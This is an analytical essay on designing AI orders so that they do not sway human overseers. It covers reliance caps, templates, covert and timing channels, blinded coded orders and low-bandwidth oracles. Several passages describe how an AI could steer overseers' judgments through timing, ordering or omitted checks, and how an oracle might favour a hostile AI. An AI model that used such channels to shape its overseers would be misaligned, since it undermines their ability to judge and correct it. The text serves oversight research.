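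A cap limits how much a person can lose by continuing to follow her own best plan. If each round is worth at most 1 to her, the loss can't exceed the cap divided by (1 − γ)². With γ at 0.95, she could have had at most 20 in total. A cap of 0.02 limits her loss to 8, but a cap of 0.05 gives no protection because it allows a loss of the full 20. These are worst cases, in which one bad step can spoil everything that follows. If each round is a fresh choice with no lasting consequences, a cap of 0.05 limits the loss to 1.

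A cap on reliance doesn't stop the risk of permanent damage from accumulating. Suppose the AI recommends an adjustment every round that would permanently ruin a cooling unit, and the technician has a 5% chance of following it each time. The chance that the unit survives 50 rounds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The AI also still has an incentive to cultivate reliance as long as the cap leaves some room for it to grow.

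A reset removes that incentive if it comes soon enough, and how soon depends on how quickly the AI can build reliance. With the figures above, 15 rounds is short enough. If a cultivating message had an η of 0.2 instead of 0.01, the AI would make up the loss from sending it within one more round, so even a two-round session would be too long. Messages that strong could raise reliance from zero to about 0.96 in a 15-round session. A reset also can't repair the cooling unit, and if the person was trusting to begin with, reliance will still be high after it.

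Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, which would not remove a person's habit of relying on the AI. Erasing the AI's record of its conversations might stop it from exploiting information about the technician, but she would return on Monday as ready to follow it as before. A reset would have to change her habit, perhaps through a long break from the system or a period of working without it. Caps have a related weakness, since the people who enforce them may also rely on AI.

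Neither safeguard restores lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operators practice, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. The technician's permission to ignore the AI is of little use if she can no longer diagnose a pump.

The person in Oberman's model infers nothing from the advice she gets. If she is told to turn, for example, she doesn't conclude that there is traffic ahead. Someone who can also learn from advice has more options, so she can guarantee herself at least as much, and the model's limits on her loss still hold. But Oberman leaves open whether her position worsens steadily as she relies more on the advice, as it does for the person in the model.

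### How people update their trust

Whether people come to rely on an AI depends largely on how well they think it performs. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured this with 240 participants, who made 7,200 decisions in total. They worked on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy was fixed for each kind of task. For each item, participants either accepted the AI's output or acted on their own.

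Participants changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. Suppose the technician initially trusts the AI's diagnoses as much as if she had seen five right and five wrong, so she expects it to be right half the time. She then sees ten correct diagnoses. Under Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to 15/20 = 0.75. If she updates half as much, it rises only to about 0.63.

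People who update their beliefs slowly will trust an AI too little if it is better than they expected, and too much if it has become worse. For example, if a new version of the AI were less accurate, a technician who had learned to trust it would go on trusting it for longer than the evidence warranted. But people don't underreact to every kind of evidence. Biswas and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a few visible errors reduced trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify.

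Trust also carried over between tasks. If a participant's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues' rational standard, starting afresh on each task, seems too strict, because a system that is good at one task may well be better than average at another, and a sensible person who knew nothing else would take that into account. The carry-over is a problem mainly when the tasks have little in common. An AI that could choose which jobs an overseer saw first could start with the ones it does best and gain more trust on later jobs without saying anything false.

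Whether participants accepted the AI's output depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was, rather than on their confidence in themselves. This finding supplies a link missing from Oberman's model. When an order works, people have evidence that the AI is competent, which leads them to follow more of its orders. A designer could break this link only by hiding the results of the technician's repairs from her, but she needs those results to judge the AI.

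A person can also come to rely on an AI more without thinking better of it. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's steps stop paying close attention to them. If the technician had to confirm 50 orders a day, she might start confirming them unread while thinking no better of the AI than before, so a survey of her opinions would not detect the change.

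## Minimal formats, fixed templates and coded orders

Editing an AI's orders can remove information from which a technician would infer beliefs, but even careful editing won't stop her from getting used to obeying if she approves 50 orders a day without reading them. A designer might limit each order to the action required, or have people write all the orders in advance so that the AI only chooses among them. The most drastic option is to put the orders in code, so that she can carry them out without knowing what they do.

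### Cutting an order down to the act

Suppose the AI writes to the technician, "Please restore the setting that the night shift changed, because the servers could overheat. This fix worked in three of the last four cases." A minimal format, which allows no reasons or descriptions, would reduce this to "Restore the setting." Excluding reasons keeps the AI from arguing for the repair or choosing whether to mention the three successes or the one failure, and excluding descriptions keeps it from including a false claim about the night shift.

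A restricted format is useful because a reviewer can see at a glance whether an order contains anything besides an act, without having to decide whether the AI's reasons are honest.

But the technician blamed the AI because of which repair it ordered, not how it worded the order, so she could draw the same conclusion from a bare "Restore the setting."

Ride-hailing apps have long used something close to a minimal format. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 American cities for *Working with Machines* (2015). A request showed the passenger's name, photograph, rating and location, and an Uber driver had 15 seconds to accept it. The app didn't show why it had picked that driver, and the companies said only that requests generally went to the closest driver.

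One driver closely watched the other cars on the map. If a request came from more than ten minutes away while three other drivers were waiting near the passenger, this driver assumed the system had made a mistake with the locations and rejected the request. The only other explanation the driver saw was that all three had turned the passenger down, which seemed very unlikely. The driver may have been wrong about the mistake, because ratings and time spent logged in also affected who got a request. Another driver sometimes went as far as 17 miles for a passenger, reasoning that hardly anyone else was working.

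So the drivers came up with their own explanations for the requests, and these affected whether they obeyed. One driver knew that Lyft searched a wider area the longer a driver had been waiting, so he switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests. Drivers who didn't know this blamed errors in the system or thought that people with higher ratings were getting priority. When they asked on online forums about odd requests, they mostly got sympathy, because nobody there knew the answer either.

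*Algorithm Sensemaking* (Möhlmann, Alves de Lima Salge and Marabelli, 2023), a later case study of Uber, concludes that this kind of theorising lets workers keep up with an algorithm's instructions. If so, workers have a practical reason to keep theorising, and leaving out explanations won't stop them.

A minimal format therefore prevents the AI from promoting its own explanation, but the worker guesses at one instead. For someone who only carries out orders, a wrong guess may lead to nothing worse than a missed fare. A wrong guess is more serious for an overseer, who might blame a working system for a glitch that never happened and would have no explanation from the AI to check.

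### Forms that people write in advance

Under a minimal format, the AI still writes its own orders. With fixed templates, people write forms such as "Replace the pump in room __", and the AI picks a form and fills in a room number from a list. If none of the forms has a box for free text, the AI has no control over tone or description.

Computer scientists have worked on a closely related problem since the 1970s. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to keep the data from the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks every other message, the program must still send its owner a bill, and it could encode the data in that bill. Lampson notes that restricting the bill's form can reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that reducing it to zero takes more far-reaching measures. An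 order in a fixed template resembles a restricted bill because the AI has to send it and can use any choices the template leaves open to convey more than the order.

Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel because it exists to carry information. A covert channel is one that nobody intended to carry information. For example, one program can send a signal by varying how heavily it loads a computer, and another can detect the signal from how much the computer slows down. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, says timing channels transmit information by when something happens rather than what happens. The AI used a timing channel when it held back "Restore the setting" from Friday to Monday.

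The comparison is imperfect, because Lampson's owner is trying to decode the bill and the technician isn't looking for hidden messages. She will miss much of what a determined spy could extract, but she can still draw ordinary conclusions from how the AI uses the forms:

| What the AI still chooses | What the technician might infer | How a designer could fix it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which form to send | Which part failed, and who was to blame | Use one form for several faults | Unnecessary jobs |
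| When to send it | A late order means a minor fault | Send orders only on the hour | The room stays hot for longer |
| The sequence of jobs | The first job is the likeliest cure | Shuffle the jobs | She may start with the wrong one |
| Who receives it | The AI thinks well of her work | Follow a rota | Novices get difficult repairs |
| What to leave unasked | Nothing else needs checking | Ask for every check every time | More work after every fault |

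The last row concerns an order that the AI leaves out. Suppose all faults share one form, "Restart the unit", so the technician learns nothing from the choice of form. The form has an optional box that asks for a photograph of the settings panel. The AI ticks the box after 80% of the faults it didn't cause but only 20% of those it did. If the technician knows these rates and finds the box empty, her probability that the AI was at fault should rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.57. If she doesn't know these rates, she learns nothing from the empty box, and she has no photograph to examine either.

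Lampson's general remedy is masking, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. He compares this to industrial purchasing, where a buyer can work out the bill from the seller's published specifications. To apply masking in the technician's case, people would have to set the sending times, the sequence, the rota and the checks, leaving the AI to choose only the form. If they also wrote a rule for choosing the form from the sensor readings, they would no longer need the AI.

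Lampson says masking may require slowing the program down, and that a customer who can accept some leakage could limit it more efficiently. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who thought that closing covert channels carried an "unreasonable performance penalty". Lipner considered giving each user a virtual clock that depended only on that user's own activity, but doubted it would work because users also have a sense of time outside the system. The technician also has outside sources of information, since she has a watch and can feel how hot the room is.

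### Replaying a month of orders

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, an exact standard for blocking influence in computer systems. According to SRI, the institute whose researchers developed the theory, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second sees afterwards. Purdue University's *Noninterference* treats this as a security policy, a requirement that engineers can verify a system against.

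We can apply the standard to the technician by comparing two versions of the same month that differ only in whether the AI makes a wrong setting. The mistake is noninterfering if she receives the same orders at the same times in both versions. Four separate repair orders can't meet this standard, because she has to receive "Restore the setting" only in the version with the mistake.

An influence-blind design has a weaker requirement than this. Its orders may depend on faults, as long as the AI doesn't choose the orders for their effect on the overseer's judgment. To test this, a designer could run a simulated month twice, once with five-star ratings from the technician and once with one-star ratings, and require identical orders. Templates make this test much easier because choices from a fixed list are simple to compare, while two freely written messages could differ in many harmless ways.

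Passing the test wouldn't prove that the AI was influence-blind. If training on earlier ratings had taught it to send bad news on Mondays, it would do so in both versions. It wouldn't need information about this technician's ratings, because the habit would already suit the average rater.

### Judging a courier by a dot on a map

In *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) found evidence that a fixed format can leave plenty of room for influence. They interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers who used food delivery platforms in China. The customer's tracking screen works like a template, showing the courier as a dot on a map with an estimated arrival time and a few stages such as "meal picked up".

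Customers drew conclusions about the courier's character from the dot. If it stopped, some decided that the courier was dawdling. One customer saw a courier turn round and concluded that he was "playing tricks" by fitting in someone else's order. Another criticised a courier who was actually passing through an area with poor reception.

The couriers expected these judgments and changed how they worked because of them. One said he had learned the importance of "looking normal", which meant always appearing to move forward on the map. Another knew shortcuts but often kept to the platform's route, because the shortcuts had no signal and he would have disappeared from the map. A third sometimes delivered first to the customer who seemed most likely to complain, even if another was closer.

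The couriers acted partly to influence the people judging them. They did this through a screen they hadn't designed, and it sometimes made their routes longer. An AI limited to templates could learn to do the same if its training rewarded good ratings. It would only need to repeat whatever had raised its ratings before, even if it didn't understand its overseers the way the couriers understand their customers.

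The study relies on interviews, and the couriers had an unusually strong motive because complaints could lead to fines. Some couriers didn't adjust to the screen at all, and some customers distrusted it. Still, customers suggested that the platform give reasons, which is a difficulty for anyone who favours minimal formats. One didn't mind a late delivery as long as she knew why, and Meng and colleagues also recommend that platforms supply more context.

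Platforms may have their own reasons to give workers less information. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, a nine-month study of Uber drivers, found that the company's control over drivers depended on its knowing much more than they did. So a designer who withholds information to avoid influencing workers' opinions could end up with more power over what they do.

Workers can recover some of what the format hides by pooling their information. In early 2023, Uber introduced fares in London that no longer depended simply on time and distance. The app didn't show drivers what passengers had paid. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) combined records that 258 British drivers had obtained under data protection law, covering 1.5 million trips. The records showed that Uber's median share of the fare had risen and was as high as 50% on some trips.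 A designer who tests only what one worker can infer from one message will underestimate what a few hundred workers can find out together.

### A shop manager who always said "no worries"

Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, where an AI recommended dismissing an employee, is a much smaller example of how people form opinions of an AI manager. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the AI, Luna, directed three employees over Slack. It approved every request for time off, even when that left no staff and the shop had to close. Employees arrived late 27 times, and each time Luna replied with some version of "no worries" or "no stress".

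A designer could have written that reply as a template. It contained nothing about how Luna works, but it never changed, which was good evidence that lateness had no consequences. One employee, Kaia Rivera, said Luna was probably the most lenient boss she had ever had. She also said it forgot things and that she had to "boss the boss".

Rivera was right about Luna's memory. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. According to Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness*, Luna recommended the dismissal only after researchers had asked it to search its memory and review its policies. An overseer would want to know Rivera's opinion of Luna, which came largely from working under Luna's instructions.

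Luna's messages were far from minimal, and three employees in one shop are too few to establish much. Templates would also have prevented some of Luna's mistakes. It once posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel, which it couldn't have done if people had written all its messages in advance.

Staff might form fewer beliefs about an AI manager if they didn't know it was one. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* reports that some applicants for jobs at the shop apparently didn't know their interviewer was an AI. But staff can't watch for an AI's mistakes if they don't know it exists, so this doesn't help a designer who wants them to oversee it.

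### Orders in code

Blinded drug trials use a more promising method. Some patients get a drug and others a placebo, and the staff treating them don't know who gets which. A nurse looks up a patient's kit number and dispenses the matching kit. The kits look alike, and someone else keeps the list of what they contain. The nurse gives each patient the assigned treatment, but if the numbers follow no pattern, reading one doesn't make the nurse think the patient is more or less likely to be getting the drug. *Methods of Blinding in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Assessing Pharmacologic Treatments* (Boutron, Estellat and colleagues, 2006) calls blinding a cornerstone of evaluating treatments, because results can be biased without it.

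The technician would need new equipment for this. Suppose each cooling unit has a single slot, and the four repairs come as sealed cartridges of the same size and weight. One contains a pump, one a filter, one a sensor, and one a chip that restores the correct setting. The supplier numbers the cartridges from 1 to 4 at random and sends the list only to the AI. After every repair, the technician gets a new set with new numbers. When the room overheats, the AI orders "Insert cartridge 3", she inserts it, and the room cools.

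If the AI was at fault, she needs the cartridge with the chip. That cartridge is equally likely to have any of the four numbers, so the chance of this order is 0.25. The chance of this order is also 0.25 if the pump, the filter or the sensor failed, so it is 0.25 overall. Her posterior probability that the AI was at fault is therefore 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.25 = 0.25, the same as her prior.

| Orders | Jobs per fault | Bits about the cause | Bits about whether the AI was at fault |
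|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate repair orders | 1 | 2 | 0.811 |
| Restoring the setting plus one other job | 2 | 1.189 | 0 |
| Four sealed cartridges | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the earlier arrangement, which added a job to every repair. That job was unnecessary, because the cartridges protect the technician's opinion of the AI just as well without it.

This is the best counterexample to the inseparability claim. The technician's act is useful, it depends on something only the AI knows, and she understands the AI's policy. Yet all she learns about the fault from her order is that a unit needs repair. The correlation argument fails here because, although she can tell one number from another, the number identifies the repair only in combination with the list, which she doesn't have.

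This arrangement would wrongly count as a violation of noninterference, because a different fault would have led to a different number. The same criticism appears in Purdue University's slides, which use the example of a stream cipher, a method that hides each bit of a message by combining it with a random bit. Changing the message changes what an eavesdropper sees, but she learns nothing from the change.

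A looser standard, nondeducibility, requires only that an observer can't rule anything out. The slides suggest this may be too weak. A cipher would still meet the standard even if its supposedly random bit were 0 in 99% of cases, which would let an eavesdropper guess almost the whole message.

The cartridges have the same weakness. Suppose the supplier's machine prints the number 4 on the chip's cartridge 70% of the time and each of the other numbers 10% of the time. When the AI orders "Insert cartridge 4", the technician can't rule out any cause. But that order has a probability of 0.7 if the AI was at fault and 0.1 after any other fault, so her probability that the AI was at fault rises from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.7 / (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.7. The code fully protects her opinion only if the numbers are truly random.

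Blind computation applies the same idea to machines, letting a computer process data that its operator can't read. Suppose a hospital wants an outside computer to add 20 to a secret number, 37. Both sides use arithmetic that returns to 0 after 99. The hospital picks a random number, 58, and sends 37 + 58 = 95. The computer adds 20 and returns 15. The hospital subtracts 58, going from 0 back to 99, and gets 57, which is 37 + 20. The operator learns nothing about the secret, because any number from 0 to 99 could have produced the 95.

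More elaborate encryption can handle much longer calculations, but it makes them far slower. Some schemes also hide which calculation the machine is doing. A computer suits this work because it doesn't need to understand the task, whereas people often need to understand it and are more likely to guess what they are handling.

### How often people see through the code

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking people which treatment they think they received. But *Blinding and sham control methods in trials*, a review of non-drug treatments for pain, found that only 35 of the 150 comparison treatments probably designed to blind participants were checked this way. *Methodological and reporting recommendations for clinical trials in Nutritional Psychiatry* also notes that researchers rarely assess blinding. It is therefore unclear how often blinding fails.

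Results are mixed when researchers do check. Many use Bang's index, which is 1 if everyone in a group guesses correctly, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone guesses wrongly. *Blinding Measured* reviewed 54 acupuncture studies with 4,783 patients and judged that 33 (61%) might have been adequately blinded. The average index was 0.34 for real acupuncture and −0.20 for the sham version, so patients in both groups tended to think they were getting the real treatment.

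*Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* surveyed women in two trials of a procedure on the lining of the womb. Of the 139 women who had the procedure, 64% guessed correctly which treatment they had received, 13% guessed wrongly and the rest didn't know. Of the 139 who had a placebo, 52% guessed correctly and 29% wrongly. The blinding indices were 0.51 and 0.23, so both groups did better than chance.

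The people who judge the results can also work out which treatment a code stands for. In *Effect of percutaneous electrical stimulation with high-frequency alternating currents at 30 kHz*, participants who received sham stimulation tended to believe it was real, with a blinding index of −0.44. But blinding failed for the evaluator, who was in the overseer's position. The evaluator's index was 0.48 for people who had the real treatment and 0.46 for those who had the sham.

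These treatments are probably harder to disguise than a pill or a sealed cartridge, because patients can feel needles and electric currents. Correct guesses don't always mean that the code leaked. *Blinding of outcome assessors and its association with outcome*, which looked at a stroke trial, points out that an assessor who believes in a treatment may guess that patients who do well have received it. If the treatment works, that assessor will often be right without any other clue.

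The technician could learn about the cartridges the same way. Suppose the room cools within five minutes 90% of the time after the AI corrects a wrong setting, but only 20% of the time after any other repair. If the room cools that quickly, her probability that the AI was at fault rises to 0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.6. The designer could prevent this by hiding the temperature from her, but then she couldn't tell whether the repair had worked.

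### Work that people can't do blind

Coded orders work for the technician because an engineer has already put the skilled part of each repair inside a cartridge. She only has to push the cartridge into a slot, which a fairly simple machine could do. Companies that hire people through an AI usually want them to do more. One of Rivera's duties at the shop is to watch for shoplifters, which she can't do without knowing what she is looking for. A person counting pigeons has to know that they are pigeons, and a driver needs to know where to go.

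A designer can sometimes hide part of a job, such as by having a driver deliver a sealed parcel knowing only the address. But the driver then can't tell whether the parcel contains medicine or something illegal. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents could cause physical crimes by hiring people to carry out tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) studied RentAHuman, the marketplace where AI agents recruit workers, which reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of launching. The study warns that such sites make it much easier to recruit accomplices for the physical parts of an attack. A worker who understands a job may refuse it, and coded orders would remove that obstacle.

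Ordinary workers rely on the details too. Some of the women drivers Lee and colleagues interviewed wouldn't accept male passengers at night if they had no photograph, and many drivers turned down passengers whom other drivers had reported on forums for bad behaviour. The apps already penalised drivers for using their judgment, by lowering their acceptance rate for every refusal, whatever the reason. If the request had contained only a number and a place to stop, drivers would have had nothing to base that judgment on. The staff of the café in Stockholm also needed to know that the AI was ordering eggs before they could object that there was no stove.

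Job security helps people refuse bad orders, but only if they can recognise them. Andon Labs formally employs the staff of its San Francisco shop and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026), so an employee there could presumably refuse one of Luna's orders without losing wages. But if Luna gave its orders in code, the employee wouldn't know which ones to refuse.

Drug trials deal with this danger partly by having people review the treatments before packing them in numbered kits. Engineers could check that none of the four cartridges would damage a cooling unit, even if the AI chose the wrong one. The technician could then follow a coded order fairly safely without understanding it. This works only when people can list every possible act in advance and check that each is harmless wherever the AI might order it. A chip that is safe in one unit could set the wrong temperature in another.

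Trials also need a way to break the code. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* describes formal unblinding, in which investigators find out what a patient has received, for example in an emergency. If the technician smells smoke after inserting cartridge 3, she needs to be able to call someone who can look up its contents. That person can't depend on the AI, so the supplier would have to send the list to a human as well.

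## Limits on bandwidth

A designer could limit how many different orders the AI can send, instead of using a code to hide what each order means. An output channel that allows only a few possible messages is called a low-bandwidth channel. The technician's four repair orders already form one, since two bits are enough to specify any of them. Such a limit is attractive because a designer can count the possible messages without understanding the AI.

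### Choosing answers from a short list

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study oracles, AIs that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets its highest reward from escaping, and at least one of its possible answers would lead its users to release it. A low-bandwidth oracle can't give that answer, because it has to choose from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. The simplest list is "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, they suggest estimating how long a dangerous message would have to be and permitting only shorter ones, though nobody knows how long that is.

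The oracle's reward must also depend only on its current answer. If later answers counted too, the oracle could give a series of individually harmless answers that were dangerous in combination.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prefer questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning the best answer would be the same if nobody heard it. The question "Which stock will do best next week?" can fail this test, because investors who hear the answer may buy that stock. The oracle could then earn its reward by making an unlikely outcome happen instead of predicting a likely one.

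They warn against splitting up a question to get round the limit. Suppose a designer is confident that 5-bit messages are safe, but her question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit reply. She could ask each of two oracles for half of the answer. This is safe if she can check and reward one half before she requests the other. If she can only judge the halves together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit if the message gets them released. Some of the 1,024 pairs may be dangerous even if all 32 of the 5-bit answers are safe.

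### From answers to orders

Repair orders easily meet some of these conditions. A pump's condition doesn't depend on whether the AI tells anyone about it, so announcing the best order doesn't change which order is best. The employer can also reward each order separately by checking whether the room has cooled an hour later. "Train Ana to lead the night shift" is riskier. If the AI's reward depends on how well Ana does, the training could make her the best candidate even though she wasn't before.

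The Friday rating breaks the rule about rewards. If the technician gets one 2-bit order every working day, her rating covers five orders, which together make a 10-bit message with 1,024 possible versions. An AI trained on that rating has a reason to plan the week's orders as a whole.

Orders are also harder to check than answers. An answer has no effect until somebody decides to act on it, whereas a worker may carry out an order straight away. The designer has to work out what each order does in every room and what the orders do in combination. "Open the inlet valve" and "Close the outlet valve" may each be safe alone but burst a pipe together.

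### What a limit guarantees

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the list to prevent an escape, but limiting messages can also limit how far a belief rises. Take any claim E and any message m. The two can't occur together more often than E occurs, so P(E and m) is at most P(E). Dividing by P(m) gives:

P(E given m) = P(E and m) / P(m) ≤ P(E) / P(m)

If there are 2^k possible messages and all are equally likely, the probability of each message, P(m), is 1/2^k. A k-bit message can then multiply the probability a person assigns to a claim by at most 2^k.

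| Bits | Equally likely messages | Highest a 1% belief can go | Highest a 25% belief can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 4% | 100% |
| 5 | 32 | 32% | 100% |
| 6 | 64 | 64% | 100% |
| 7 | 128 | 100% | 100% |

From seven bits on, the bound puts no effective limit on a belief that starts at 1%. For the technician, even a 2-bit limit gives no protection. Her prior that the AI was at fault was 0.25 and each of the original orders had a probability of 0.25, so the bound on her belief after any order was 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. "Restore the setting" raised her belief to 1.

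Statisticians use the same reasoning to protect data that they use to test several theories. Each test result reveals something about the data, and an analyst who adapts her next theory to earlier results can end up with one that fits only by chance. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that if her earlier results fit into k bits, there are at most 2^k sets of results she could have seen, so the chance that her next analysis goes wrong grows at most 2^k-fold.

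The bound limits how far a belief can rise but often not how far it can fall. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI is sabotaging the cooling system. A single bit can't raise that above 2%, but it can reduce it to zero, because the opposite claim only has to go from 99% to 100%. A low-bandwidth channel therefore makes it hard for an AI to convince someone of something far-fetched, but does much less to stop it from easing a suspicion.

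### Rare messages and real readers

The 2^k limit depends on the messages being equally likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a dangerous leak on any day, and the AI sends "Stop" when it finds one and "OK" otherwise. Although there are only two messages, "Stop" raises the technician's belief in a leak from 1% to 100%. The messages carry an average of only 0.081 bits about the leak per day, so the average does not show how large this jump is.

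*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) makes the same point about max-information, which measures the largest jump that any result can cause. For many procedures, max-information is far larger than the mutual information or has no limit. A designer can still get a guarantee by accepting a small chance β that it fails. Among N messages, those with a probability below β/N have a combined probability of at most β. The rest can multiply a belief by at most N/β. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) gives a bound of this form. With two messages and β at 5%, a 1% belief could rise to 40%, so allowing for rare messages removes most of the protection.

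P(m) in the bound is also the reader's own estimate of how likely the message is. If the technician thinks "Stop" is rare and reliable, her belief will change sharply every time it arrives, even if the AI sends it twice a week.

Readers don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. This is a problem for a designer who limits bandwidth to keep each message weak. A message that should double a 1% belief might raise it to 3% or 4%, more than the bound allows. The technician might well believe a much stronger message less than she should.

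A small change in belief may also be enough to change a decision. If an overseer approves plans when she is at least 90% sure they are safe, and she is 89% sure of this one, a single bit can easily be enough for her to approve it. The prosecutor who doubled his convictions used only one bit per defendant, either "points to guilt" or "points to innocence".

### Persuading with few messages

In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019), Aybas and Turkel study how much a sender loses when it can choose from only k messages. It loses nothing if k is at least the number of acts available to the receiver. An overseer who can only approve or reject has two possible acts, so an AI limited to one bit can steer her as effectively as one that can write her a hundred pages, provided she reasons correctly and knows the AI's policy.

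The limit matters when the person has more choices. Suppose that after each fault, the technician's manager can buy a better pump, filter, sensor or controller (the part that stores the settings), or buy nothing. He buys a part only if he is at least 60% sure that it caused the fault. The four causes are equally likely, and the AI earns the same reward for every purchase.

With two messages, the AI's best policy is to say "Buy a pump" after every pump fault and after just enough other faults to leave him exactly 60% sure the pump failed. Otherwise it says "Buy nothing." With three messages, it can recommend a pump, a filter or a sensor, and pick one of these at random when the controller failed. He is 75% sure the recommended part failed, and always buys it.

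| Messages allowed | Faults followed by a purchase | Right part | Wrong part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 25% | 17% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% | 25% |

Cutting the list from three messages to two prevents a third of the wrong purchases but also two thirds of the right ones. Adding a fourth message would let the AI name the right part every time without changing its own payoff. In this example, a slightly longer list could be better for the manager than a short one.

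Aybas and Turkel prove that adding one message to the k a sender already has can raise the sender's payoff by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). Going from two messages to three adds 140% here, and could add at most 200% in any case, while going from 21 to 22 can add at most 10%. Shortening a long list of messages therefore doesn't have to reduce an AI's influence much until the list is very short.

### What the limit costs in useful work

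Limited bandwidth can make a helpful AI much less effective. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) studies problems in which the options look alike to the receiver beforehand. It shows that a sender with k messages for n options can always get at least k/n of its best result, and in some cases no more than that.

In an example where a technician and an AI have the same goal, she must fix the one stuck valve among 100 identical ones. If the AI can choose from only four messages, each naming a different valve, she finds the right valve 4% of the time instead of 100%. The same limit can therefore remove nearly all the value of honest advice without reducing the influence of an AI whose only goal is to get a plan approved.

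A longer list reduces this drawback but weakens the guarantee. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to oracles, Armstrong suggests asking which of a million AI safety projects to fund. Naming one takes about 20 bits, but the bound stops limiting a belief held at 1% probability once an answer reaches seven bits. People also need a way to score the answer. Armstrong would fund a second team chosen at random and reward the oracle if the team it chose did better over the year, so every question requires a year's wait and a second grant.

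Armstrong says a restricted oracle rules out long discussions, so users also lose the chance to clarify what they mean. The café staff in Stockholm could argue with their AI manager about the eggs, but a manager limited to four fixed orders couldn't have replied with a better plan.

Limiting the oracle to a list of answers doesn't guarantee that it will choose honestly, even if every answer looks safe to the people who wrote the list. A commenter on the contest imagines a hostile AI that is about to take power and would give the oracle the highest possible reward if it succeeded. If one of the permitted answers would lead people to stop that AI, the oracle would have a reason to recommend a different one.

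### A year of orders

The technician gets a 2-bit order on each of 250 working days, or 500 bits a year. Dwork and colleagues show that limits of this kind add up over a series of steps, even when each step depends on earlier results. Three orders total 6 bits. The fourth brings the total to 8, at which point the bound no longer limits a 1% belief, so a guarantee that seems strong for a single question lasts less than a week in an ordinary job.

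The 500 bits are an upper limit, and most of them concern pumps and filters. But even a little relevant information in each order adds up. Suppose a working AI causes a quarter of the faults and a defective one causes half, and the technician thinks there is a 1% chance that hers is defective. Each "Restore the setting", the order for a fault the AI caused, doubles the odds that the AI is defective, and each other order multiplies those odds by two thirds. If 20 of her first 40 orders are "Restore the setting", the odds grow by a factor of about 315 and her estimate rises from 1% to 76%. A designer who stopped this accumulation would also stop her from discovering a defective AI.

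One way to slow the accumulation of information is to make most messages identical. Dwork and colleagues describe a method that answers an analyst's yes-or-no questions about protected data. If nearly all the answers are the same, the full record of answers can be described briefly, so it reveals little about the data.

A designer could apply this by limiting the AI to ten orders a year. If the AI chooses one of four orders or silence each day, it can convey up to 580 bits a year without the cap and about 78 with it. Even a limit of one order a year allows almost 10 bits, because the AI also chooses the day. An office with more than ten faults a year would have to diagnose the rest itself, which would keep its staff in practice.

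A short list of possible instructions does protect against one danger, that an AI gains power over a person as she comes to rely on it more over time. Oberman's result that growing reliance never leaves a person with more control assumes that the AI can recommend anything she could do herself. This assumption is realistic for a chatbot but not for an AI that can only give four repair orders. Even a technician who always obeyed it would only do those four repairs, so relying on the AI more needn't give it more power. Memory resets, by contrast, don't limit what a fully reliant person might be told to do in a single session.

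### Whether bits measure danger

A limit in bits caps the number of options the AI has, but not how harmful they are. Readers of *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) argued about whether that number is a useful measure of danger. Fischer wants to get an acceptable answer from an untrusted AI. He assumes that acceptable answers are plentiful and dangerous ones are rare, because only a carefully chosen answer would serve the AI's own goals. He proposes that the user rule out most answers at random and ask the AI for an acceptable one from the rest.

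For example, suppose a million answers are acceptable and ten of those are dangerous. If the user keeps one answer in 10,000 at random, the AI should still have about 100 acceptable ones to choose from, but the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most 10/10,000, or 0.1%.

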